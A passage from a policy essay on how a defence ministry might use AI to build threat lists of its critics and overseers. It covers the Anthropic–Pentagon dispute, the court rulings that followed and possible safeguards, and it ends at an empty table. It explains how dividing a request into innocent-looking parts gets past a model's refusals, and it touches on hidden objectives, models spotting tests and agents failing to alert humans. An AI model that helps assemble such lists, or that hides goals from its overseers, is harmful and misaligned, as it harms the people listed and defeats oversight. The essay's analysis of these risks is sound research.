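The senator has the most protection. If the Pentagon tried to punish her for questions at a hearing, the Speech or Debate Clause would probably stop it, and the First Amendment would cover what she said elsewhere. For example, Senator Mark Kelly, a retired Navy captain on the Armed Services Committee, appeared in a video in November 2025 telling troops that they could refuse illegal orders. The Pentagon censured him and moved to reduce his retired rank, which would have cut his pension. A federal judge blocked this in February 2026 on First Amendment grounds, and the government appealed. But Kelly knew what the Pentagon was doing to him. If officers merely gave the senator vaguer briefings because of her score, she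 would struggle to prove it, and courts rarely hear complaints from individual members of Congress about losing influence. Her better remedy would be to persuade her committee to demand the list.

The professor's legal protection depends much more on her finding out that she is listed. If she learned that the Pentagon had a file on her articles, she could ask a court to order it deleted under the Privacy Act. If she lost a grant because of them, she could sue under the First Amendment. As long as the list is only a watch list and remains secret, a suit would probably fail under *Laird*. Her research contacts abroad might also give an intelligence agency a lawful reason to look into her. If she were a foreign citizen on a temporary visa, she would lose the Privacy Act's protection and most of the protection of Executive Order 12333.

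The engineer has the least legal protection, even though she may know the most about the system. Directive 5200.27 doesn't protect her because it covers people outside the Defense Department. In *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment does not protect what public employees say as part of their official duties. If reporting faults is part of her job, the Pentagon could count her reports against her without violating the First Amendment, although whistleblower laws might protect some of them. The Privacy Act's ban on recording protected speech might not cover the reports either. If the Pentagon then revoked her security clearance, she could not ask a court to decide whether she was a risk. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court left that judgement almost entirely to the executive.

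## Could the AI model or its maker refuse?

An engineer who refused to build a list of critics could lose her security clearance, and the ministry could give the job to someone else. But the ministry would probably buy its language model from a company, and that company might have made such a list harder to produce.

The company could train the model to decline certain requests, sell it under a contract that forbids certain uses, or withdraw or change it after learning of misuse. Training can work even if nobody at the company knows what the ministry has asked for. A contract deters a ministry only if somebody might notice a breach, and the company can withdraw the model only while it still controls it.

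### What developers train their models to refuse

Davidson and colleagues worry that AI could make coups easier by replacing the people who might refuse to take part. Anthropic responds to the same worry in its constitution for Claude, which it published in January 2026 and uses in training. The constitution tells Claude to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. To judge legitimacy, Claude is supposed to consider whether people are using a fair process, remain accountable to bodies such as courts, and act openly.

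A list of the military's overseers would fail the test of accountability, because it would weaken the people who check the military. But a single request may not make this obvious, since governments also keep lawful watch lists secret and a defence ministry has good reason to look for spies. The constitution's absolute ban covers only attempts to seize an extreme and illegitimate degree of control, so Claude has to use its judgement about anything smaller, such as a file on one professor.

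OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, lists persecution and mass surveillance among the harms its models should never facilitate. Companies can change such promises. Google's published principles ruled out surveillance technology that violated international norms until the company dropped that commitment in February 2025.

The rules may also not cover the models that governments buy. OpenAI says its principles apply to all deployments of its models, but Anthropic wrote its constitution for general-access models and acknowledges that some specialised models do not fully fit it. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the public version of Claude has three layers of protection (training, automatic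 safeguards and a usage policy), and Claude Gov has only some of these. Claude Gov may therefore not refuse everything the public version does.

A company can also remove refusals for a customer it trusts. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the main US public health agency, was using the public version of Claude, which declined some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the government to fix this. This was reasonable for people who study dangerous diseases, but a defence ministry could ask for similar treatment.

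Studies of what models can do offer some indirect evidence about what they will agree to do. Models identified anonymous reviewers in a study by Desai and colleagues and guessed people's politics in one by Lee and colleagues, so they will do work that could contribute to profiling dissidents. The results do not show how often a model would agree to the profiling itself, because neither study measured refusals and the researchers were not asking for help to punish anyone.

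### Why a divided task is hard to refuse

If an official asks for a list of professors who are dangerous because they criticise the army, a model trained on rules like Anthropic's has a clear reason to decline. That reason is harder to see if three officials split the work, asking the model on different days to summarise a professor's articles, translate an interview she gave abroad, and tidy up a table. Students and journalists make the same requests all the time, and a model that refused them would be of little use.

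None of the three requests shows what the ministry plans to do with the results. Somebody else can combine the results in a spreadsheet, as Turkey's navy did with its officers' records, so the AI model would have no chance to refuse that step.

Suppose a model refuses 95% of requests for a complete list of critics, but only 2% of requests for any innocent-looking part of that task. If there are ten parts and the refusals are independent, the model will complete all ten about 82% of the time. An official can also reword a request that the model has declined.

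People in bureaucracies face the same difficulty, but they may notice something odd about the names and can talk to colleagues. A model usually has only the information in its task.

An AI agent that handled the whole job would be more likely to recognise the job's purpose. But it might not act on that knowledge, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

The ministry may not need to divide the task at all, since a vague request for "threats to military readiness" does not mention critics.

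A company can look for patterns across many requests only if it can see the requests. The public version of Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. On Claude Gov, a more limited safeguard gives each prompt a risk score. Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the safeguard cannot stop the model from answering. In practice, only the government could notice that its own staff were assembling a list.

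### The two uses Anthropic excluded

Contracts can forbid a use outright, whatever the model would agree to do. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began over two such terms.

American defence and intelligence agencies started using Claude in 2024. Anthropic gave them a looser usage policy than its other customers, and by January 2026 it allowed foreign intelligence analysis, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. The policy never allowed mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon did not treat these limits as a danger at the time. It gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

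In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two exclusions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. The company also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

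The surveillance exclusion may not have covered the imagined list. Scoring a million citizens to find the dangerous ones looks like mass surveillance, but compiling files on one senator, one professor and one engineer may not. The exclusion also would not have protected foreigners.

The exclusion would also have been hard to enforce. It was purely contractual, as the California court found. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts or technically block a forbidden use, so it would probably have learned of a breach only from a leak or a news report.

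### From the ultimatum to the injunction

On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his staff to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services. Negotiations with Anthropic continued politely by email while both sides argued their case in public. Amodei published an essay warning of "AI-enabled totalitarianism" and gave an interview to the *New York Times*.

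Hegseth met him on 24 February. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that allows the Pentagon to exclude a supplier on national security grounds. He might instead treat the company as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions.

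Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, including non-military business. Within hours, OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon, according to Huamani's *Judge* (2026), an Associated Press report.

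The formal designation followed on 3 March, and Anthropic received the letter on 4 March. That day, Emil Michael, the official leading the negotiations, emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

Anthropic sued on 9 March, and Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked the measures on 26 March. Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic* (2026) quotes her rejecting the "Orwellian notion that an American company may be branded a potential adversary" for disagreeing with the government. The military was still using Claude at the time, mainly through a Palantir system, to identify and prioritise targets in Iran.

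Lin's order did not require the Pentagon to keep using Claude. The government appealed, but both sides agreed to pause the appeal until a court in Washington ruled on a related case.

### The August ruling

On 27 August Lin made her decision final. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech, and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Hegseth had broken the law he used for the designation, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system.

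The government's whole justification was a four-page memo in which Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war, perhaps through a backdoor. The government largely abandoned this argument in court after Anthropic showed that it had no access to models once the Pentagon deployed them. The government then questioned whether Anthropic could be trusted, arguing that a company behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press" might secretly alter a future model before delivering it.

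Government lawyers said that the Pentagon would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused its terms quietly. Lin was not persuaded, because the Pentagon had accepted the two exclusions for about two years and mentioned a supply-chain risk only after the dispute became public. Emails from early March also suggested that the Pentagon still wanted a deal. This is good evidence about motive, but the Pentagon's earlier tolerance is not conclusive because its general contract policy had changed in January.

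Some of the Pentagon's complaints had a practical basis. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the military would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the exclusions. Anthropic may have meant this as a concession, but a commander would not want to phone a supplier during an operation. The Pentagon also cannot easily check a model for hidden behaviour. Huamani reports that Justice Department lawyers called AI models "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the department could not evaluate them as it would hardware. Lin accepted that models are black boxes but found Anthropic's no riskier than any other company's.

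She left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology, reports that her ruling also covered eight other agencies' decisions to stop using Anthropic's products. It also reports that the Pentagon had completed about two-thirds of its move away from Claude by June.

The government said it would appeal, according to The Next Web's *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*. Michael insisted that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" (Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*). Hegseth had designated the company under two laws and Lin had ruled on only one, so Michael was not simply defying the ruling.

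### The case in Washington

Anthropic had to challenge the other designation, made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. On 8 April that court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The court said it was weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

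On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority thought it reasonable for Hegseth to worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail (Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026)). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a company does not become a supply-chain risk under this law by openly holding a customer to its terms (ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026)).

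| | Case in San Francisco | Case in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | A defence procurement law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| First decision | Blocked the designation, 26 March | Refused to suspend it, 8 April |
| Main decision | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful, by two votes to one, 25 September |
| Was it retaliation for speech? | Yes | No |
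| What followed | The government said it would appeal | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, 13 October |

The courts disagreed partly because they were applying different laws, but they also reached opposite conclusions on whether the Pentagon had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. Lin focused on what the company had said in public, while the Washington majority focused on the terms Anthropic had refused.

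The digital rights group EFF notes in *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026) that Lin left open whether a company's choice of restrictions is itself protected speech. Under her ruling, other suppliers have some protection if they criticise the government in public, but might have less if they quietly refuse to help with a list of critics.

Anthropic argues that the Washington decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). CCIA, a technology industry association that supported Anthropic in court, also warns of growing uncertainty for contractors in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary in key parts of its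 ruling and argues that Congress's words indicate a different kind of threat.

The case was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear it, because that court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### Who should set the limits?

The government's best argument is that voters choose the president and Congress, who decide what the armed forces may do, and nobody elected Amodei. This argument applies even if Anthropic is trustworthy. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, makes the case more calmly in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He accepts that a company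 may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a critical supplier keeping control over lawful military uses.

This is the principle of civilian control, which a list of critics would also undermine. If suppliers could choose which lawful operations to support, a company with very different politics from Anthropic's could obstruct a policy that voters had chosen. Anthropic also set its limits itself and could have dropped them for money.

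The argument is weaker if the law does not cover the harm. Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's spokesman, said in February that the department had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal" (WFMD, a radio station in Maryland). But a secret score based on published articles and purchased data might be legal, so "all lawful uses" could include much of compiling the list.

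EFF supported Anthropic in court but shares some of the government's unease. It doesn't want Americans' privacy to depend on closed-door negotiations between the military and a company, and blames Congress for failing to pass better laws. A statute would answer the government's objection, because elected lawmakers would have written the limit. It could also bind every supplier and the Pentagon itself.

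### How close is this to the imagined list?

The dispute resembles the scenario in that a defence ministry classed an important and critical developer as a security risk. Michael's memo also reads a little like the ministry's scoring formula in the scenario. Michael described the company's risk level as rising when Anthropic insisted on its terms, then when it allegedly asked for an approval role, and then when it went to the press. He described it as rising a final time because of reports that an Anthropic executive had questioned how the military used Claude in an operation. Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

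Most of these steps measure opposition to what the Pentagon wanted, so, like an engineer's complaints, they are poor proxies for sabotage. The memo's concern about Anthropic's power over a widely used model was easier to understand, but the company had much less of that power than Michael thought.

The differences are at least as important. People made this decision, and there is no sign that an AI system recommended it. They labelled a company rather than ranking individuals. They also acted publicly, so Anthropic knew what had happened and could sue within ten days, with lawyers and a file of emails to support its case. A professor with a secret threat score would have none of these advantages.

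The designation may still have affected individuals. Thirty-eight people who work at major AI companies told Lin that it threatened to "chill open deliberation" among those who best understand the technology. They signed their names, so they are not good examples of people frightened into silence. But an engineer who saw what happened to Anthropic might hesitate to report a fault in a military system.

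### The Pentagon's other suppliers

In May 2026 the Pentagon made agreements with eight other companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, AWS, to use their AI on classified networks. Until shortly before then, Anthropic had been the only AI supplier approved for classified military work, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*. Michael said in June that OpenAI's models and Google's Gemini were also replacing Claude on these networks.

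The Pentagon has good reasons to want several suppliers, since any one could fail, raise its prices or fall behind. But having several also makes one supplier's refusal less effective. A ministry that wants a list of critics needs only one willing company. If each of eight suppliers had a 70% chance of refusing, and decided independently, the chance that all eight refused would be less than 6%. A ministry could also take a model that anyone can download and retrain it to refuse less.

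If officials followed Hegseth's January order, the new agreements let the Pentagon use the models for any lawful purpose. A supplier that discovered a list of critics would then have to show that the list was illegal, not just wrong. OpenAI has said that its agreement rules out mass domestic surveillance. Amodei, whose company competes with OpenAI, called that agreement's safeguards "safety theater" in a leaked message to his staff. A term like OpenAI's would raise the same questions as Anthropic's about whether a short list of critics counts as mass surveillance and how the company would find out about the list.

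### Withdrawing or changing the model

A company that did find out might want to withdraw its model, but Anthropic could not have withdrawn the models it had already supplied. Once the Pentagon or a contractor has deployed a version of Claude, Anthropic cannot access it, alter it or shut it down. It also cannot send an update, as it could with ordinary software. It has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before approving.

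The company can still refuse to supply the next version. Because AI improves quickly, this would matter, but mainly for demanding work such as cyber operations. The military can keep using an old model to read articles and sort names for years.

An AI company may also find it difficult to stop supplying the military. When Hegseth blacklisted Anthropic, he said it would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during the changeover, though Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

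NSPM-11, Trump's June 2026 memorandum on AI and national security, is meant to apply these limits to suppliers generally. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system the military depends on, or significantly change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agency heads must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have repeatedly acted against the memorandum's policies. They can make exceptions for up to a year at a time, but must report each one to the president's advisers.

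Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), an alert from an American law firm, reads this as an order to drop AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The memorandum does not quite go that far, but an agency could easily decide that a company that insists on forbidding a particular use has kept the power to "prevent use of" its system.

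There are good reasons for the rule. Soldiers could die if a supplier switched off a system in the middle of a battle, and a hacker or foreign agent might gain the same ability to shut it down. A ban on hidden changes also makes it a little harder for a company to build a secret loyalty into military AI. But the rule also removes a way for a responsible company to stop the system if the government itself were the danger.

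The memorandum is less clear about models that have learned to refuse. It requires military AI to be "steerable", meaning that the government can shape its behaviour to pursue given objectives. An official could argue that a model that refuses to rank critics fails this requirement. A supplier could reply that the memorandum also forbids unlawful surveillance and the censorship of free speech, so a model that refuses to help with either complies with it. The agency that wanted the list would probably settle the argument.

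The company could also tell Congress what it knew, but a new order may make this harder. According to another Crowell & Moring alert, Trump directed federal contractors on 20 November 2026 to notify the White House immediately if Congress asks about their work for the executive branch, and to withhold any communications that officials consider protected by executive privilege. If the senator's committee asked the company whether the ministry was scoring lawmakers, the White House would hear about the question and could tell the company which documents to withhold.

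## What safeguards inside the state would prevent it?

Workable safeguards have to let the ministry find a spy who is a professor without letting it treat her articles as evidence. The simplest safeguard would be a law forbidding the ministry to score lawmakers, academics or its own engineers at all, but foreign intelligence services would then know which jobs to recruit in.

### The case for screening

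The engineer Noshir Gowadia helped design the propulsion system of the B-2, the American stealth bomber. After he left the company that built it, China paid him to help design an exhaust nozzle that would make a cruise missile harder to detect. A jury convicted him in 2010, and he was sentenced to 32 years in prison. Some academics and politicians have also concealed foreign ties, as the convictions of the chemist Charles Lieber and the former congressman David Rivera show.

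The Executive Office of the President said in its 2024 memorandum on AI and national security that rival states had used "research collaborations, investment schemes, insider threats, and advanced cyber espionage" to obtain American science. President Trump has since rescinded the memorandum, but his Pentagon's plan to screen academics responds to the same worry.

This kind of screening looks for payments, concealment and unusual use of secrets. Gowadia, for example, had hidden some of his trips to China, and investigators could look into that without knowing his opinion of the Air Force.

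### A definition that leaves out lawful speech

A statute could define a threat as a person whom specific facts connect to violence, sabotage, espionage or another serious crime. It could also forbid officials to add points to a person's score for lawful speech, publications, votes, hearings or reports of faults. If the ban left out the word "solely", which weakens many existing American rules, the senator, the professor and the engineer would score zero under the ministry's formula.

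Writing the definition of a threat into law would mainly prevent officials from gradually widening it, because they would need a new law to do so. It would also give an analyst a reason to refuse an order. It would do less to prevent the use of proxies, such as a professor's foreign contacts. The law also cannot exclude speech completely, because a man who posts that he will kill a general has given real evidence of his intentions, and somebody has to judge whether he means it.

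Listings based on association are harder still to prevent. *Terrorist Watchlist*, a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, describes a category of "exceptions" on the American watch list for people who do not meet the standard of reasonable suspicion but have some connection to a known or suspected terrorist. A professor who interviews militants' families might qualify.

Officials have also stretched definitions after earlier reforms. Defending Rights & Dissent points out that in the 1980s, a few years after Congress exposed the FBI's political surveillance, the bureau investigated opponents of military aid to El Salvador as international terrorists. NSPM-7 lets officials decide which motives count as warning signs. In *Enemies of the State*, a report for the campaign group Free Press, Jindia and Benavidez (2026) complain that the memorandum sets no standards for its application. That goes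 too far, since agencies must still follow existing law.

### Separating foreign targeting from domestic data

The ministry could run its foreign targeting software on a separate network, with different staff and no access to citizens' records. Anyone who wanted to move a name between the foreign and domestic systems would have to request it in writing. This would make it harder for an official to use a system like Lavender against the country's own population. If a system began to treat its overseers as obstacles, their names might still be in its training data, but it would have no files on them to score.

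However, some records may be both foreign intelligence and information about an American, such as a work call between the professor and a witness in Pakistan. Toh and Ayoub note that even the 2024 memorandum left agencies to decide how the limits on collecting Americans' information applied to training and using AI models.

Separation can also lead to deaths. In August 2001 an FBI analyst misread the rules dividing intelligence work from criminal work and kept a criminal investigator out of the search for Khalid al-Mihdhar. Two weeks later al-Mihdhar helped hijack one of the planes used in the September 11 attacks. A quick, recorded request for access would have been safer than a complete ban or unrestricted sharing.

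### Approval by a judge

Only the FBI nominates people to the watch list for purely domestic terrorism, and the screening centre that makes the final decision is part of the FBI. If a judge or an independent body had to approve each citizen's listing first, the bureau would need to present facts about the person. This safeguard would work against both a minister's political order and an AI system's unexplained high score, because neither supplies such facts. It would also keep the list short, since no court could examine 10,000 names.

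The weakness of requiring a judge's approval is that the judge usually hears only one side. In 2016 and 2017, the court that approves intelligence surveillance allowed the FBI to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's first campaign. The Justice Department's inspector general later found at least 17 significant errors and omissions in the applications, and an FBI lawyer pleaded guilty to altering an email. The inspector general then reviewed 29 other applications. The FBI could not produce the supporting files for four of them, and the other 25 all contained apparent errors or unsupported statements. The department later said that only two of the errors were material. A lawyer with a security clearance, assigned to argue against each listing, might catch some errors like these.

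American surveillance law lets the attorney general approve urgent surveillance and apply to the court within seven days. This addresses the objection, often raised by officials, that courts are too slow for emergencies. A watch list could follow the same rule, with the name removed automatically if the judge refused.

### Logs of who changed what

A tamper-evident log would record every change to the criteria, the examples and the threshold, and who made it. Each entry would contain a short code calculated from the entry before it, so if somebody altered an old entry, its code would no longer match the one stored in the next. An inspector outside the ministry who kept a copy of the latest code could tell whether anyone had changed earlier entries.

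This is the best protection against an official who asks for a list of critics and later blames the computer. Davidson and colleagues recommend a similar check for AI models, in which developers calculate a model's digital fingerprint immediately after training and store it in several places. A changed fingerprint would reveal later tampering, but not a secret loyalty added during training. They also want staff to review logs for patterns across many sessions, taking each user's job into account. This might reveal that three officials had divided up a task that a model would have refused as a whole.

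A log can't record a phone call or a private spreadsheet, and it is useless if nobody reads it. Organisations also have a reason to keep poor logs, because a court can demand them as evidence. Davidson and colleagues consider senior insiders the most serious threat to the security of AI projects. In a ministry, this would mean that the minister must not be able to edit the log or choose who inspects it.

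### Tests with fictitious critics

Testers could add invented academics to a copy of the ministry's data. Half might be critics of the army, and the other half would have the same jobs, travel and contacts but not criticise it. If the system gave the critics higher threat scores, something would be wrong. The test would not show whether the cause was an order, a loose definition, a secret loyalty or the system's own reasoning, but it would give the ministry a reason to stop using the system while somebody found out.

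A system could flag no critics in a test and still list hundreds of real ones. If none of 300 fictitious critics reached the threshold, the testers could be about 95% confident that the system flagged fewer than 1% of such people. In a country with 50,000 real critics, 1% would be 500 names. Testers would need about 30,000 fictitious critics to lower that limit to five names.

A capable model might also recognise that it is being tested. Davidson and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained a hidden objective into a model and asked several teams to find it. Teams with access to the training data succeeded, while a team that could only question the model failed. The Pentagon may not always get access to training data. According to Toh and Ayoub, its innovation unit found in 2022 that contractors tended to leave out even basic details of how their algorithms worked, and that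 the department depended on them to monitor themselves. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, has since halved the staff of the office that oversees testing of 268 major weapons systems and ended all its contractor support, though that office might not cover software that ranks people.

### Time limits and rejection rates for reviewers

In the earlier example of a million people, the system listed 10,089 names, of which only 90 were real threats. One officer spending 20 seconds on each name could approve the list in 56 hours. Spending 30 minutes on each would take about 5,000 hours, or two and a half working years, and a ministry that had to pay for this would probably raise its threshold for listing someone.

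Minimum times are easy to evade, because an officer can open a file and leave it unread. The ministry should also measure how many names each reviewer rejects. A reviewer who rejected only 10% of the names on that list would be approving about 9,000 innocent people. Inspectors could test reviewers by adding the names of people they know to be harmless, much as airports test their staff by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. Reviewers could also record their own opinion before seeing the score, which might reduce automation bias.

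These measures would catch errors by the software, including some caused by misalignment. They would offer little protection against an order from a superior. If a minister wanted the professor on the list, the reviewer could spend the full 30 minutes on her file and approve it anyway.

### What watch-list appeals have achieved

A person who learns that she is on a list can point out mistakes that nobody inside the agency would notice. The American watch list gives some evidence of how often this works. Between December 2021 and September 2023, US citizens, nationals and permanent residents sent the Department of Homeland Security about 20,000 complaints over travel screening. According to GAO, only 289 of them involved the watch list.

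| Outcome | Complaints | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 171 | 59% |
| Removed from the list | 88 | 31% |
| Never on the list, but mistaken for someone who was | 21 | 7% |
| Moved to a less restrictive part of the list | 9 | 3% |

About two in five complaints therefore led to a correction or some relief. The share of wrong entries on the whole list may be lower, because people with good cases may be more likely to complain and agencies remove some people whose circumstances have changed. But a process that takes almost a third of its users off the list should reach more people. Just Security's *Oversight Board's Watchlist Report Underscores Need for Major Overhaul* puts the number of Americans on the main list at about 6,000. If the number was similar during those two years, at most about one in 20 of them complained.

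Most of the others probably did not know they were listed, because the government normally refuses to confirm or deny it. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Mislabeled as a Threat* found that travellers who complain generally do not learn why officers singled them out. People whom the government bars from flying can ask for confirmation and, where possible, reasons. The Congressional Research Service's *Terrorist Databases and the No Fly List* (2016) reports that courts had ruled an earlier version of the appeals process unconstitutional. Nine people asked for more information in the period GAO studied. By the end of that period, the government had moved one to a less restrictive list and the other eight were still waiting.

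GAO made 24 recommendations to seven agencies on preventing and correcting such problems, but none would help a professor who was only being monitored and had never missed a flight.

Governments sometimes have good reason to keep a watch list secret, since a spy who knows she is on it can destroy evidence. But American law requires the authorities to notify the target of a criminal wiretap, normally within 90 days of its end, though a judge can postpone the notice for good cause. The law could set a similar deadline for telling people that they were put on a watch list.

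The people who hear an appeal also need the power to decide it. Heckman (2026) reports in *State Department appeals board, now with limited authority, gains new members* that the Trump administration has restricted one board's ability to challenge dismissals, on the grounds that the secretary of state has the final say. Such a board might agree with an appeal but be unable to change the outcome.

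### Committees, inspectors general and whistleblowers

Davidson and colleagues want several lawmakers from every major party to receive information about powerful AI systems, so that the leader's allies cannot suppress it. If an AI had compiled a threat list, those lawmakers might be on it and asking about their own files. In 2014 the CIA's inspector general found that five agency employees had improperly accessed computers used by Senate staff who were investigating the CIA's torture of prisoners. The CIA's director had denied such access, and one of the agency's lawyers had reported the Senate staff to the Justice Department for possible crimes.

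An inspector general's staff work inside the agency and can demand documents that an outsider would not know existed. In December 2024 the Justice Department's inspector general reported that prosecutors looking for leaks had obtained the communications records of two members of Congress and 43 congressional staff. Investigators had picked many of them largely because they had seen secret material for their oversight work shortly before it appeared in the press. Most of the events dated from 2017 and 2018, so the report came too late to prevent any harm.

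Audits can also change little even when they come early. Toh and Ayoub describe a 2022 audit in which the Pentagon's inspector general found that officials developing augmented-reality headsets had set no basic measures for whether soldiers would be comfortable using them. The following year, a congressman said that most soldiers had reported at least one physical impairment. An inspector could similarly ask what share of wrong names the ministry was prepared to accept from a ranking system.

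Committees and inspectors often start investigating because of a tip. An engineer who sees an odd change to the criteria needs a secure way to report it and protection for her job and security clearance. A whistleblower can expose a list however it came about, but only if she understands what she has seen.

### The state of the American overseers

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), a federal body, reviews counterterrorism programmes. It needs three members to conduct business, former member Travis LeBlanc told Hendrix in *Watching the Watchers*. In January 2025 Trump fired LeBlanc and two other Democrats. Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025) reported in May that a judge had ruled the dismissals of LeBlanc and Edward Felten illegal. In July the federal appeals court in Washington suspended that ruling (D.C.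 Circuit, 2025), and the two men have stayed off the board while the case continues.

By April 2026 the board had a single member, Beth Williams, who had served in the Justice Department in Trump's first term. Senator Ron Wyden complained that she had published a report in favour of more warrantless spying, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). The board can still issue staff reports under rules it adopted before the firings. PCLOB's *Events and Press* describes the board's continuing role in checking the safeguards on personal data that moves between the European Union and the United States.

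In November 2026 the Brennan Center was still urging judges to protect the board, in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (2026). That month the DC Circuit was weighing the removal of members of two small boards, following a Supreme Court ruling on the dismissal of agency heads, according to *DC Circuit weighs Trump's takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling* (Birle, 2026).

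The offices that protect whistleblowers have lost independence too. Michigan Public's *Appeals court rules Trump can fire board members of independent agencies* (2025) reports that judges let Trump dismiss Hampton Dellinger, whose office investigated reprisals against federal whistleblowers. Michigan Public's *Appeals court hands Trump a victory* (2025) reports that in December 2025 the appeals court also upheld the firing of a member of the board that hears federal employees' appeals. In January 2025, Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's. A judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general.

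GAO is better protected because it belongs to Congress, and only Congress can remove its head during a 15-year term, but the president nominates that person. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Nominations* (2026) lists a November hearing for Trump's choice, Eric Ueland, who ran White House legislative affairs in Trump's first term. That background does not prove Ueland would be lenient, but the Senate's decision will affect audits long after Trump leaves office.

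### Published proposals for reform

Toh and Ayoub wrote their recommendations in March 2026, when Biden's rules on AI and national security were still in force. Those rules let an agency's chief AI officer waive safeguards that created "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations" and renew the waiver every year without limit. Toh and Ayoub wanted waivers only for specific, serious security reasons, for at most a year, and with a plan to bring the system into compliance. They also called for public summaries of high-impact systems, a larger testing office, and contracts that give the Pentagon enough data to audit what it buys.

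Trump rescinded the rules three months later, so Congress would now have to write the safeguards first and then close their loopholes. Since 2025 Congress has required the Pentagon to tell the defence committees whenever it waives its policy on autonomous weapons, and to explain why and for how long. It could require a similar report whenever an agency uses AI to list citizens as threats.

Davidson and colleagues propose broader rules for much more capable AI. Government AI systems would have to follow the law and could not serve partisan interests. The military would buy AI from several independent developers and divide control of it, so that no one person commanded enough for a coup. AI systems would also alert independent bodies when somebody asked for help with a coup. Current models may need a lot of training before they would do this reliably, since none of OpenAI's agents alerted a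 human during the attack on Hugging Face.

They admit that their rules could reduce productivity and that a powerful leader could remove many of them. One of their replies, written in April 2025, was that a government cannot change a supplier's terms on its own. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon has weakened that argument, because the Pentagon kept the terms it wanted by turning to other suppliers. Another reply has held up better. Many leaders might abuse power only if it were easy, so even a safeguard that a determined leader could remove would stop some of them. Powerful people also have a selfish reason to support such rules, because a minister who controls the list today may be on it after the next election.

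### One professor, from definition to watch list

Suppose a professor studies civilian deaths in a foreign war and regularly phones witnesses there, and the ministry has adopted all these safeguards. Each safeguard could still fail.

| Stage | What goes wrong | What could catch it |
|---|---|---|
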